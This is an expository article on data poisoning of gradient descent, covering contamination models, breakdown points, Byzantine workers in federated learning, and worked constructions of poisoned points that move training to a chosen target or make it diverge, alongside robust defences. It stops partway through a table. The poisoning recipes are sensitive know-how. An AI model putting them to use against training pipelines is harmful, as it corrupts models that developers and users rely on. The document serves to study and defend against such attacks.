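# Data poisoning that steers gradient descent away from a clean solution, and robust aggregation of gradients as a defence

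## Gradient descent, averages and contaminated data

Gradient descent fits most machine-learning models to their data, from a straight line through a scatter of points to a neural network with billions of parameters. It starts with some setting of the parameters and computes, for each training example, the direction in which a small change would most reduce the error on that example. It then moves the parameters along the average of those directions and repeats the process. Averaging works well on ordinary data, but a single extreme value can move an average any distance.

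In a data poisoning attack on this procedure, someone who can contribute training examples chooses them so that the average gradient points the wrong way. Robust aggregation defends against this by replacing the average with a summary that a few extreme gradients can shift only slightly. Statisticians developed the ideas behind this defence in the 1960s to deal with faulty measurements rather than attackers.

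### Loss, gradient and update

A loss function ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly a model with parameters θ fits a training example z. In linear regression with one input, the example is a pair (x, y), the model predicts θx, and the usual loss is ½(y − θx)². The per-example gradient is the derivative of this loss with respect to θ, which is −(y − θx)x. At θ = 1, the example (2, 5) has an error of 3 and a gradient of −6. The gradient is negative, so raising θ slightly would lower the loss.

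Logistic regression, which predicts a label of 0 or 1, has a similar gradient. The model gives label 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), and the gradient is (p − y)x. Since p and y both lie between 0 and 1, a wrong label can never produce a gradient larger in magnitude than x. Linear regression has no such limit, so an extreme value of y is enough to produce a huge gradient.

Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, call the average loss over the whole population of possible examples the risk. Nobody can compute the risk, because nobody has the whole population. Empirical risk minimisation therefore minimises the average loss over the n examples at hand, and gradient descent does this with the update

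θ ← θ − η × (1/n) Σ ∇ℓ(θ; zᵢ)

where ∇ℓ(θ; zᵢ) is the gradient on example i and η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual variant for large models, averages over a small random batch at each step instead of over all n examples.

The clean solution, θ*, is the parameter that gradient descent would reach on the uncontaminated data. Prasad and colleagues use the same symbol for the minimiser of the risk on the clean population. The two differ by sampling error, which shrinks as the clean sample grows. When the loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, θ* does not depend on where training starts. A neural network's loss has many low points, so θ* can only mean the parameter that the same run, from the same start, would reach without the poison.

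### Five numbers

The simplest model predicts the same number θ for every data point z, with loss ½(θ − z)². The gradient for each example is θ − z, and the mean gradient is θ minus the mean of the data, so gradient descent settles at the mean. With the data 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and a step size of 0.5, θ starts at 0, moves to 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and approaches 6.

If 104 replaces the 4, the same procedure goes from 0 to 13, 19.5 and 22.75, and approaches 26, which is far from all four remaining clean numbers. With 1004 instead, it approaches 206. The median of the five numbers moves from 6 to 7 with either bad value. A trainer who used the median of the five gradients at each step instead of their mean would end at 7.

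A larger sample does not protect the mean from corrupted data. Kamath (2024) points out in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* that one corrupted point among n can make the error of the mean arbitrarily large. If the sample is bigger, the attacker only has to pick a more extreme value.

### Models of contamination

To say what a defence guarantees, one has to say what the attacker may do to the data. The oldest formal answer is Peter Huber's, from 1964. In Huber contamination each data point comes from the mixture

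(1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the clean distribution, Q is any distribution at all, and ε is the contamination share, the poisoned fraction of the whole mixed data set. One can picture a biased coin: with probability 1 − ε the next point comes from P, and with probability ε the attacker supplies it. The number of poisoned points is then itself random. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes that the model fixes only its expected value. With 1,000 points and ε = 0.05 the expected number is 50, and the actual one usually falls between about 36 and 64.

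A Huber attacker can add points but cannot remove any, and chooses Q without seeing the clean sample. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, work with a stronger attacker. Under strong contamination, the attacker inspects a clean sample of n points and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. The replacement of 4 by 104 above was a strong-contamination attack with ε = 1/5. If the attacker could only have added 104 as a sixth number, the mean would have risen to about 22.3 instead of 26, and the median to 6.5 instead of 7. Deleting a well-chosen clean point does extra damage because it removes weight from the side opposite the poison.

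*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) distinguishes one intermediate case, an oblivious attacker who must choose which points to corrupt, and how, before seeing the sample. This attacker can coordinate the corrupted points with one another, whereas in Huber's model they are independent draws from Q.

When an attacker adds points to a clean data set of fixed size, it is often easier to use the poisoning ratio, r = ε/(1 − ε), which is the number of poisoned points per clean point. Adding 50 poisoned points to 1,000 clean ones gives r = 0.05 and ε = 50/1,050, or about 0.048. The two numbers are close when both are small, but the gap grows with ε, and at ε = 1/2, r is 1. Notation varies in the literature. Kamath uses η for the contamination share, while Prasad and colleagues use it for the step size.

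*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls Huber's model quite pessimistic because, at a constant contamination rate ε, no estimator converges to the truth as the sample grows. In Diakonikolas and Kane's explanation, the clean data are normal with standard deviation 1, and two candidate means lie close together. The attacker can choose a different contaminating distribution Q for each candidate so that both mixtures have exactly the same distribution. Even an infinite sample then cannot show which candidate is correct. At ε = 0.1 this is possible for means up to about 0.28 apart, so any estimate misses one of the two by at least 0.14. For small ε the gap grows roughly in proportion to ε. Some distance from the clean solution, called the error floor, therefore remains however long training runs and however much data it uses.

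### Breakdown point and influence function

Robust statistics has two standard measures of how strongly contamination affects an estimator. One is the breakdown point, the smallest share of contaminated data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. Frank Hampel introduced it in 1968, and David Donoho and Huber later developed a version for finite samples, based on how many of the n points an attacker must replace.

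*The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives the finite-sample breakdown point of the median of n numbers as ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. For five numbers that is 3/5. Replacing 4 and 5 with 1004 and 1005 gives a median of 8, which is still one of the clean values. Replacing 6 with 1006 as well moves the median to 1004. The mean breaks down after a single replacement, a share of 1/n, which tends to zero as the sample grows. The mean is therefore usually said to have a breakdown point of 0 and the median one half. One half is also the maximum for any estimator that shifts by a constant whenever all the data shift by that constant. Past that share, the poisoned points are the majority, and nothing in the data identifies the minority as clean.

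The breakdown point is a coarse measure, though. Replacing two of the five numbers moved the median from 6 to 8, a large error for data that spanned only 4 to 8, yet the median had not broken down. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, thought that uncritically insisting on a breakdown point near 50% was as foolish as uncritically using a method with a breakdown point below 5%.

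The influence function measures the effect of a very small contamination. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Let T(P) be the value that the estimator takes on distribution P, and let δ_z be the distribution that always yields the value z. Then

IF(z) = limit, as ε → 0, of [T((1 − ε)P + εδ_z) − T(P)] / ε

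If P has mean μ, the mixture has mean (1 − ε)μ + εz, which differs from μ by ε(z − μ). The influence of a point at z on the mean is therefore z − μ, which grows without bound as z moves away from μ. For a distribution with density p and median m, the influence on the median is 1/(2p(m)) if z is above m and −1/(2p(m)) if z is below m, no matter how far away z is. For the standard normal distribution, these values are about ±1.25. Contaminating 1% of such data at z = 100 moves the mean by 1 and the median by about 0.013.

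Around 1970, John Tukey proposed a version for actual data, called the sensitivity curve. You add one imaginary observation, measure how far the estimate moves, and multiply that by the new sample size. Adding 106 to the numbers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 gives a sensitivity of 100 for the mean and 3 for the median. Adding 1006 instead gives 1,000 for the mean and still 3 for the median.

According to Huber, Tukey was apparently the first to recognise, in a 1960 paper, how sensitive some standard methods are to tiny departures from their assumptions. Tukey worried more about contamination too slight to detect than about wild values, which people notice, and he showed that the effects of such slight contamination can be large. The same concern applies to poisoning, because an attacker who expects the trainer to throw out a value of 1004 will submit a less conspicuous one.

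### What an attacker wants, can do and knows

In an availability attack, the attacker tries to make the trained model useless in general. In a model-targeted attack, the attacker tries to make training end at a chosen parameter w, called the target parameter. A backdoor attack leaves the model's ordinary performance intact but plants one specific response to a trigger, such as a small sticker in an image.

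How close an attacker can bring training to w depends on the poisoning ratio and the gradients the attacker can cause, and therefore on the attacker's access to training. The most limited attacker inserts data once, before training begins, for instance by publishing web pages that a developer later collects. The poisoned examples then stay fixed, but their gradients change as θ moves. In the earlier linear model, the poisoned example x = 1, y = 10 has a gradient of −10 at θ = 0, which pulls θ strongly upwards. The gradient is −1 at θ = 9 and zero at θ = 10, so the pull weakens as the model comes to fit the poisoned example. The attacker has to allow for this in advance.

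An attacker who can insert fresh data at every step avoids this problem. The attacker sees the current θ and submits x = 1 and y = θ + 10, so the gradient is −10 every time. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) study this form of access in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* because it makes data poisoning comparable to attacks on gradients, which an attacker can usually recompute at each iteration. They observe that in earlier work on poisoning neural networks, the attacker crafted the poison only once.

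Even an attacker who supplies fresh data can produce only the gradients that valid examples give. If the trainer accepts only inputs and outputs between −1 and 1, then at θ = 0.5 no example in the linear model has a gradient larger than 1.5. An image for the classifier that Bouaziz and colleagues attack consists of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. A modern network has far more parameters than that, so varying the image can produce only a small part of the space of conceivable gradients.

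That restriction disappears when the attacker can report gradients directly, which requires training to be split between a server and workers. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) describes this arrangement with one server and n workers. In each round, the server sends the current θ to every worker, and each honest worker computes a gradient from its own data sample and sends it back. The server combines the n vectors with an aggregation rule, ordinarily the mean, and updates θ. Federated learning, in which phones or hospitals keep their data and send only model updates, has this form. The server never receives the data, so it cannot check whether a reported vector is a real gradient.

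Up to f of the workers may be Byzantine, meaning they may send any vector. The word comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and co-authors on computers that fail in arbitrary ways, which they illustrated with Byzantine generals trying to agree on a plan when some of them are traitors. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of the work by Blanchard and colleagues, lists attackers among the causes, but also causes that involve no malice, such as software bugs, network delays and biased local data.

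If the server averages the workers' gradients, a single Byzantine worker can control the result. Suppose that four honest workers report gradients of 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, which sum to 4, and that the attacker wants the average of all five to be −1. The five reports must then sum to −5, so the attacker sends −9, and the server steps uphill instead of downhill. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, for any rule that adds up the workers' vectors with fixed non-zero weights, a single Byzantine worker can make the result equal any vector, and so prevent training from converging. Changing the weights does not help unless it is already known which worker to ignore.

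In this example the attacker had to know what the honest workers would send. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule and every honest vector, and can act together. *Robust Signal Detection* describes the attacker in the strong contamination model as knowing the original data, the true model and the algorithm that will process the sample. Bouaziz and colleagues assume a somewhat less informed attacker, who knows the current parameters, the update method and the aggregation rule but does not see the clean batch, and estimates the honest gradients from a separate sample of similar data. Other attackers in the literature know at most the model's architecture.

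A guarantee proved against an all-knowing attacker also holds against any attacker who knows less but has the same access and controls the same share of the data, so a defender has good reason to assume the attacker knows everything. An attack that works only with full knowledge shows that a defence can fail, but is much weaker evidence that an outsider could make it fail.

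## How outliers shift the point where gradient descent stops

Gradient descent stops where the mean gradient over the training data is zero. To make training end at a target parameter w, an attacker must add data whose gradients at w cancel those of the clean data. The number of poisoned points this takes depends heavily on the loss function. In ordinary linear regression, one extreme enough point among a million can reach any target. In logistic regression, reaching some targets takes more poisoned points than there are clean ones.

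### The balance condition

Take a training set in which poisoned points make up a share ε. The mean gradient over the whole set is the mean over the clean points and the mean over the poisoned points, each weighted by its share. Training can come to rest at w only if

(1 − ε) × (clean mean gradient at w) + ε × (poison mean gradient at w) = 0

Gradient descent stops where the pulls from the clean and poisoned points cancel. Each group pulls the parameters in the direction opposite to its mean gradient, with a strength equal to the length of that gradient times the group's share of the data. At the clean solution, the clean points exert no net pull. Elsewhere they generally do, so the poisoned points must pull equally hard in the opposite direction. This requires the poison's mean gradient to be 9 times as long as the clean one when ε = 10%, and 99 times as long when ε = 1%. After dividing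 by 1 − ε, the condition is that the clean mean gradient plus r times the poison mean gradient equals zero, where r = ε/(1 − ε) is the poisoning ratio.

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) calls a target w poisoning reachable at a given share of poison if some admissible set of poisoned points makes the mean gradient over the clean and poisoned data zero at w. A target that is reachable at one share stays reachable at any larger share, because the attacker can dilute the poison with points that resemble clean data. But if no data set has a zero mean gradient at w, no amount of poison can make w reachable.

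For linear and logistic regression, the condition is sufficient as well as necessary because their losses are convex, meaning that they never curve downwards. An average of convex losses is also convex, whoever supplied the data. So if the gradient on the mixed data is zero at w, then w has the lowest possible loss on those data, and gradient descent with a suitable step size will converge to w as long as no other parameter vector has an equally low loss.

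For neural networks, however, satisfying the balance condition does not guarantee that training ends at the target. Suppose a model with one parameter predicts θ²x and the only training example is x = 1, y = 4. The gradient, −2θ(4 − θ²), is zero at θ = 0, but the loss has a local peak there, so a run that starts at θ = 0.1 moves away from 0 and ends at 2. Lu and colleagues still define reachability by a zero gradient for non-convex losses, and they note that one could add requirements on curvature or stability. Without those requirements, the balance condition can only rule targets out.

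### Least squares: any target, at any share

Consider linear regression with one input, where the clean data have E[x²] = 1 (the mean of x² is 1) and a clean solution of θ* = 2. The clean mean gradient at any θ is then θ − 2. An attacker who controls 1% of the data wants training to end at w = −1, where the clean mean gradient is −3. Each poisoned point must therefore supply a gradient G such that

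0.99 × (−3) + 0.01 × G = 0

so G = 297.

At w = −1, a poisoned example (x, y) has the gradient (−x − y)x, which equals 297 for both (1, −298) and (10, −39.7). Either example moves the least-squares solution, which is the mean of xy divided by the mean of x², to w = −1. The calculation is (1.98 − 2.98)/(0.99 + 0.01) = −1 for the first example and (1.98 − 3.97)/(0.99 + 1) = −1 for the second.

The poison with x = 10 has a much less extreme output because its large input multiplies the error in the gradient. Increasing the input allows a less extreme output only up to an input of about 17.2, where the required output is about −34.5.

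An attacker who controls a smaller share of the data can still cause the same shift by choosing more extreme values. At ε = 0.1%, a poisoned point with x = 1 needs y = −2,998, while at ε = 10% it needs only y = −28.

The same method works with any number of inputs. Let g be the clean mean gradient at w, now a vector. The attacker gives every poisoned point the input x = g and the output y = w·g + 1/r, which exceeds the target model's prediction by 1/r. Each poisoned point then has the gradient (w·g − y)g = −g/r, which cancels g when multiplied by r. Lu and colleagues conclude that poisoning can reach any target at any ε above zero if inputs and outputs have no limits. Adding a regularisation term, which penalises large parameters, does not prevent this because it only changes the vector that the attacker has to cancel. When they attacked a linear regression on synthetic two-dimensional data,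 training reached the target at every poisoning ratio they tried. At smaller ratios, the poisoned points lay farther from the clean data.

Least squares therefore has a breakdown point of zero, as does the mean, which is least squares with every input equal to 1. The construction above also lets the attacker choose the exact value of the estimate.

### One data point against N users

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for a type of federated learning in which each of N users fits a local model to their own data, with a penalty of λ times the squared distance between that model and a shared global one. The attacker is one of the users and can change only their own data. For linear regression, the paper proves that the attacker needs only one example to move the global model to any target,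 whatever data the other users hold.

For example, take a model with one parameter, let λ = 1, and suppose that ten honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 2. The attacker wants the global model at −1, where the penalty for each honest user has a gradient of 2 × (−1 − 2) = −6, or −60 for all ten. To cancel this, the attacker's penalty must contribute +60, which requires a local model of −31. The penalty also pulls that local model back towards −1, so the attacker's data must supply a gradient of +60 to keep it at −31. The single example x = −60, y = 1,861 does this. The local model predicts 1,860, which is 1 too low, so the gradient is (−1) × (−60) = 60.

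With a hundred honest users, the same calculation gives a local model of −301 and the example x = −600, y = 180,601. The input has grown tenfold and the output almost a hundredfold. Farhadkhani and colleagues state that, in general, the input grows in proportion to N and the output in proportion to N². They expect that basic outlier detection could flag such an input when there are many users.

The attacker can get around this by submitting about N² examples with queries of ordinary size. Each user's loss is a sum over examples, so dividing an example's x and y by k and submitting it k² times leaves the total loss unchanged. With ten honest users and k = 10, the attacker submits 100 copies of x = −6, y = 186.1. With a hundred honest users and k = 100, the attacker submits 10,000 copies of x = −6, y = 1,806.01. The queries no longer grow with N, but the answers still grow in proportion to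 it, so a trainer who checks only the inputs would miss the obvious anomaly in the outputs. With this many copies, an attacker who is one user in a hundred may also supply a large share of the data.

### Logistic regression: a threshold

A classifier's label has only two possible values, so the attacker can no longer get a stronger pull by choosing a more extreme output.

The labels here are +1 and −1, and x̃ is an input x multiplied by its label. A model w classifies the example correctly if w·x̃ is above zero. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−w·x̃)), and its gradient is −x̃/(1 + e^(w·x̃)).

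Now take the inner product of the balance condition with w, which keeps only the part of each pull that makes w longer or shorter. If t stands for w·x̃, a single example contributes

−t/(1 + e^t)

When w misclassifies the example, t is negative and the contribution is positive, so the example pulls w towards zero. This pull grows without limit as t becomes more negative. When w classifies the example correctly, t is positive and the example pulls w outwards with strength t/(1 + e^t). That strength rises from 0 to a maximum of about 0.278 at t ≈ 1.278, then falls towards 0, because an example that the model fits confidently has almost no gradient, however far out it lies. The maximum is W(1/e), where Lambert's function W(a) is the number u for which u × e^u = a.

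Let ⟨w, g⟩ be the inner product of w with the clean mean gradient at w. If it is positive, the clean data pull w towards zero, and the poison has to pull outwards equally hard. Since each poisoned point can supply at most 0.278, the poisoning ratio must be at least

τ = max(⟨w, g⟩ / W(1/e), 0)

Lu and colleagues prove that a ratio of τ is also enough when ⟨w, g⟩ is not zero and inputs are unbounded. The attacker places all the poison on the line through g, so that its gradients point along g too, which leaves one equation to solve. If ⟨w, g⟩ is negative, the clean data move w away from the origin, so the poison only has to move it back, and any ratio above zero is enough. Other classification losses have thresholds of the same form, where the constant is 1/e (about 0.37) for the exponential loss e^(−t) and 1 for the hinge loss max(0, 1 − t), which support vector machines use.

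Suppose every clean point has x̃ = 1. At w = −1 the clean gradient is −1/(1 + e^(−1)), or −0.731, so ⟨w, g⟩ is 0.731 and τ is about 2.6, which means the attacker would have to supply 72% of the mixed data. At w = −0.1 the clean gradient is −0.525, ⟨w, g⟩ is 0.0525 and τ is about 0.19. The most effective poison has t = 1.278, so x̃ ≈ −12.8 when w = −0.1. Its gradient is 2.785, and multiplying that by 0.19 gives enough to cancel the clean gradient of −0.525, up to rounding.

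These clean data are separable, meaning some model classifies all of them correctly. The clean loss therefore keeps falling as θ grows, so there is no finite clean solution. The example shows how the threshold works, but it does not show a shift away from a finite θ*.

It also shows how little the threshold protects accuracy. Both w = −1 and w = −0.1 misclassify every clean point, because a prediction depends only on the sign of w·x. An attacker who only wants a useless classifier will choose the target nearer to zero, which needs a fourteenth as much poisoned data. Lu and colleagues found the same effect on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where halving all the parameters of a harmful logistic regression target reduced the computed threshold from 1.15 to 0.54. So τ limits how confident the model can be in its wrong predictions much more than it limits how many predictions are wrong.

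Lu and colleagues give an example with a finite clean solution, using three points on a line. The points at x = −1 and x = 1 are positive, the point at x = 0 is negative, and the model has a slope and an intercept. The clean solution has slope 0 and intercept ln 2, so every x has a probability of 2/3 of being positive. If the attacker's target doubles both parameters, that probability rises to 4/5 and the threshold is about 0.67, or two poisoned points for the three clean ones. The attacker can reach this target without extreme inputs by adding two positive examples at x = 0, which makes four positives to one negative. Allowing unlimited inputs would barely reduce the amount of poisoned data needed.

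If the target is instead half the clean solution, τ = 0. The attacker then only has to pull the parameters inwards, towards zero, and a few distant examples with contradictory labels are enough. Lu and colleagues also tested the threshold numerically on these three points. With a ratio of 0.52, their attack failed to reach the doubled parameters at any learning rate they tried. It succeeded when they divided the target by 1.1, which lowers the threshold to about 0.51.

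Lu and colleagues ran a broader test on the logical function OR, whose four input pairs form the corners of a square. They repeated each corner 50 times with a little random noise, giving 200 clean examples that logistic regression classified perfectly. They then chose a grid of target parameters that all had zero accuracy, computed τ for each, and ran an attack called gradient cancelling, which searches for poison that satisfies the balance condition. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0% exactly when the poisoning ratio reached τ. The attack's failure below τ follows from the proof, so its success above τ is more informative, because it shows that an ordinary search can find the poison predicted by the theory. The agreement was looser on data with ten features and on images of the digits 1 and 7, which Lu and colleagues attributed mainly to the search becoming harder in higher dimensions.

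### An older bound for convex losses

*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) had already given a minimum number of poisoned points needed to make training end at a chosen parameter w, for any convex loss. It compares total losses instead of gradients. If training on the mixed data ends at w, no other parameter θ can have a lower total loss on that data. So if the clean data have a higher loss at w than at θ, the poisoned points must make up the difference. Each point can contribute at most the largest possible value of its loss at θ minus its loss at w. Dividing the clean difference by that value gives the minimum number of points, apart from a correction for regularisation. This holds for every θ, so the strongest bound comes from the θ that gives the highest minimum.

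The lower bound on the number of poisoned points was fairly tight in one experiment. The attack made a support vector machine trained on 15,682 census records misclassify a chosen group of low-income people as high-income. It used 1,866 poisoned points, and no attack could have reached the same final model with fewer than about 1,667. In another experiment, where the target model had a 5% error rate at distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, the attack used 1,737 points against a lower bound of 874, so an attack that needs fewer points might exist.

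Suya and colleagues could not compute their bound for logistic regression because the largest loss difference is hard to find, and underestimating it would make the bound too high. The threshold τ avoids this problem by restricting the bound to comparisons between w and slightly shorter copies of itself, so that the loss difference depends only on the number t.

### Many classes and neural networks

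With c classes, a linear classifier has a weight vector for each class, and training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, the many-class version of the logistic loss. Lu and colleagues show that the poisoning ratio must then be at least

τ(c) = max(⟨weights, clean mean gradient⟩ / W((c − 1)/e), 0)

where the inner product runs over all the weights. The denominator is 0.278 for two classes, about 1.1 for ten and about 3.15 for two hundred, so the bound weakens as the number of classes grows. For more than two classes it is also only a necessary condition. The full balance condition is a table of c × c equations, and the bound uses only the sum of those on the diagonal.

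In their experiments, Lu and colleagues found the two-class denominator a better guide than the one in the bound they had proved, and they used it to calculate the thresholds they reported, which are therefore estimates rather than limits. For one harmful setting of a small convolutional network on MNIST, the reported threshold is 0.98, whereas the bound they proved for ten classes is about 0.25.

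The bound carries over to neural networks because the last layer of a typical classifier is a linear model applied to the features that the earlier layers compute, so its gradients must balance like those of any linear model. A ratio below τ(c) therefore rules out the target, but a higher ratio may not be enough, because the same poison must also balance the gradients of the earlier layers, and each poisoned point must be a real input that the network turns into the required features. Even if all the gradients balance at the target, training may never reach it.

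Lu and colleagues tested this on MNIST. They fixed the ratio at 1 and searched for poison that would produce targets with estimated thresholds above 1. The mean gradient on the mixed data stopped falling before it reached zero. This fits the theory, but a weak search would also have left the gradient above zero. A target whose estimated threshold is above 1 may also have a proven threshold below 1.

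### Why limits on the data raise the cost

The thresholds so far apply when the trainer accepts any input. If the trainer rejects examples outside some range, the attacker can't use the most efficient poison and must add more poisoned examples.

In the linear example with θ* = 2 and w = −1, if the trainer accepts only outputs between −10 and 10, the largest gradient the attacker can produce at w is 25, with x = 5 and y = −10. Cancelling the clean gradient of −3 then takes a ratio of poisoned to clean points of 3/25, or 12 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones. Without the limit, any ratio would be enough. If outputs must lie between −5 and 5, the required ratio rises to 0.48. Some other limits make the target impossible to reach. If every accepted example has x = 1 and an output between 0 and 10, all gradients at w = −1 lie between −11 and −1, so they have the same sign as the clean gradient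 and cannot cancel it.

Limits on the input matter most for the small logistic targets that needed so little poisoned data above. The table gives the poisoning ratio needed when every clean point has x̃ = 1.

| Target w | Inputs of any size | Inputs up to 5 in size | Inputs up to 1 in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.63 | 2.63 | 2.72 |
| −0.1 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| −0.01 | 0.018 | 0.21 | 1.01 |

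If input size is unlimited, the required ratio of poisoned to clean points falls towards zero as the target weight approaches zero, but the poison for w = −0.01 has to lie at about −128. If inputs can be no larger than B, the ratio cannot fall below 1/B. If the poison can be no larger than the clean data, the attacker needs more poisoned points than clean ones to reverse the classifier.

In high dimensions, a limit on each coordinate leaves the attacker more room than it seems to, because many small changes can add up along one direction. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, measure this room by the projected constraint size. This is the largest value of w_c·x among the accepted inputs minus the smallest, where w_c is the weight vector of the clean classifier. They prove that the test error after the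 worst possible attack is at most

(clean loss) + r × ℓ(projected constraint size)

where ℓ(s) is the loss on an example that the classifier gets wrong by a margin of s. The proof uses the fact that the poisoned model minimises the total loss on the mixed data, so its total cannot exceed that of the clean classifier on the same data. With the hinge loss, ℓ(s) is 1 + s. For a clean loss of 0.05 and r = 0.03, a size of 2 limits the error to 14% and a size of 10 limits it to 38%. At a size of 40 the bound exceeds 100% and is no use.

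Poisoning harms linear classifiers much more on some data sets than on others. Suya and colleagues ran the best known attacks at r = 0.03 against support vector machines with no defence. The error rate rose by 2.4 percentage points on the digits 1 and 7, and by 31.9 points on Enron, a collection of emails labelled as spam or legitimate. Along the direction w_c, the gap between the two class averages was 23% of the projected constraint size for the digits but only 1% for Enron. But the Enron classes also overlap much more, so this comparison cannot show how much of the difference in harm comes from the room available to the attacker.

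A second experiment on Enron comes closer to isolating the effect of the constraint size. Suya and colleagues applied two standard filters that reject points far from the class centres. The overlap between the classes barely changed, but the gap between the class averages rose from 1% to 11% of the constraint size. The attack then raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with 2.9% to 34.8% without the filters, so shrinking the constraint roughly tenfold prevented only about a fifth of the damage. Clipping the poison to the range of the clean data was more effective against Lu and colleagues' attack on MNIST, where it at least halved the accuracy lost by logistic regression.

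## How outliers make gradient descent diverge or stall

Gradient descent may never reach the minimiser of a loss, even when there is only one. Convergence depends on the step size and the curvature of the loss, and a few extreme inputs can multiply that curvature. An attacker can therefore prevent convergence without moving the minimiser.

### The stability limit

Take the quadratic loss ½H(θ − m)², where m is the minimiser and H, the second derivative, is the curvature. Its gradient is H(θ − m), so one step of gradient descent gives

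new error = (1 − ηH) × old error

where the error is θ − m and η is the step size. The error shrinks only if the factor 1 − ηH lies between −1 and 1, which requires η to be less than 2/H. When the factor is negative, every step overshoots m. When it is below −1, every overshoot is larger than the error it was meant to correct, and θ swings further and further out. With several parameters, the direction of largest curvature sets the limit.

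For the squared loss ½(y − θx)², the curvature H is the mean of x² over the training set. When x has several components, H is a matrix, and Prasad and colleagues note that it equals the covariance of the inputs if their mean is zero. H doesn't depend on the outputs y, so an attacker who wants to raise the curvature needs extreme inputs but can label them correctly.

### A correctly labelled outlier

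The numbers in this example are an illustrative calculation, not an experimental result. The clean data have a mean x² of 1 and a clean solution of θ* = 2. The attacker controls 1% of the data and gives every poisoned point the input 50 and the output 100, exactly what the clean solution predicts. The minimiser stays at 2, but the curvature rises from 1 to

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50² = 25.99

and the largest stable step size falls from 2 to about 0.077.

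At η = 0.1, the clean data alone would give a factor of 0.9 and steady convergence. With the poison, the factor is about −1.6, so θ moves from 0 to 5.2, −3.1 and then 10.2, and after 20 steps it is about 24,000 away from 2. At η = 0.05, the factor with the poison is −0.3, and θ converges, moving from 0 to 2.60, 1.82 and then 2.05.

A trainer who looked for large residuals at θ* would miss these points, because their residuals there are zero. But the points have high leverage, which *Influence Sketching* (2016) describes as how extreme a sample's location in the input space is. In this model, a point's leverage is its x² divided by the sum of x² over the data set. In a data set of 1,000 points, each of the ten poisoned points has a leverage of 0.096, almost a hundred times the average.

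The trainer can prevent the divergence by reducing the step size, but this may make training very slow. Suppose the model has a second input, which is zero for every poisoned point. In the clean data, this input has a mean square of 1 and is uncorrelated with the first. If the poisoned points have a first input of 500, η must stay below 0.0008. Reducing the error in the second parameter a hundredfold then takes more than 5,800 steps, compared with 44 steps on clean data at η = 0.1.

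### Cycles instead of escape

With squared loss, the gradient grows in proportion to the error, so each overshoot produces a larger one. The Huber loss stops this growth because it is quadratic only for errors up to a threshold δ and linear beyond it, which limits the gradient for an input x to at most δ|x|.

In the example above, let δ = 1 and let every clean input be 1 or −1, with an exact output. The poison can now add at most 0.5 to the mean gradient, which moves θ by at most 0.05 per step at η = 0.1. θ ends up alternating between about 1.974 and 2.026 instead of diverging. The bound still grows with the size of the poisoned inputs, so inputs of 500 would make the swing ten times as wide.

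Logistic regression also has a bounded gradient for any given input, but gradient descent on it can still fail to converge. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (Meng, Orvieto and colleagues, 2024) studies data that no linear model classifies perfectly, so the minimiser is finite. If λ is the largest curvature at the minimiser, gradient descent becomes unstable there once the step size η exceeds 2/λ. It then alternates between two points, and at larger step sizes it follows longer cycles and eventually becomes chaotic.

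A step size below 2/λ guarantees convergence only if gradient descent starts near the minimiser. With one parameter, any step size up to 1/λ works from every start, but Meng and colleagues prove that for every c > 1 there is a data set on which gradient descent with step size c/λ cycles. With more parameters, such data sets exist for smaller values of c too.

The data sets used in these proofs contain outliers. Meng, Goujaud and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* that the construction adds a few very large examples to a set of ordinary ones. The large examples contribute to the gradient only when the parameters enter certain regions, and they then push gradient descent into a cycle.

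An example can have little effect on gradient descent at the minimiser but a large effect elsewhere. In logistic regression, an example's curvature is p(1 − p)x², where p is the predicted probability of label 1. Suppose the minimiser is θ = 2 and an example has x = 50 and label 1. Its gradient and curvature are both almost zero there, but if an overshoot takes θ below −0.1, its gradient is close to −50. A trainer who inspected the example only at the minimiser would see a small residual and a small curvature.

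Although Meng and colleagues call these data sets unrepresentative of natural data, an attacker needs to imitate natural data closely only if the trainer checks for it. Rescaling every example to the same length rules out the cycles only in one dimension. In 5,000 dimensions, Meng and colleagues found equal-length examples on which gradient descent at η = 0.95/λ settled into a 13-step cycle. A step size below 2/L, where L bounds the curvature everywhere, is always safe, but large examples increase L and so require smaller steps.

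### Random batches

Stochastic gradient descent adds another source of instability, because a batch may contain several outliers or none. Let a be the average curvature of a batch and s² its variance between batches. When the minimiser fits every example exactly, each step multiplies the expected squared error by

(1 − ηa)² + η²s²

which is below 1 only if η is less than 2a/(a² + s²). *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) extends this limit to momentum, a common technique that carries part of each step over into the next. Applying its formula to the correctly labelled outliers above, with clean inputs of 1 or −1, gives these largest stable step sizes:

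| Batch | No momentum | Momentum 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 example | 0.00083 | 0.00008 |
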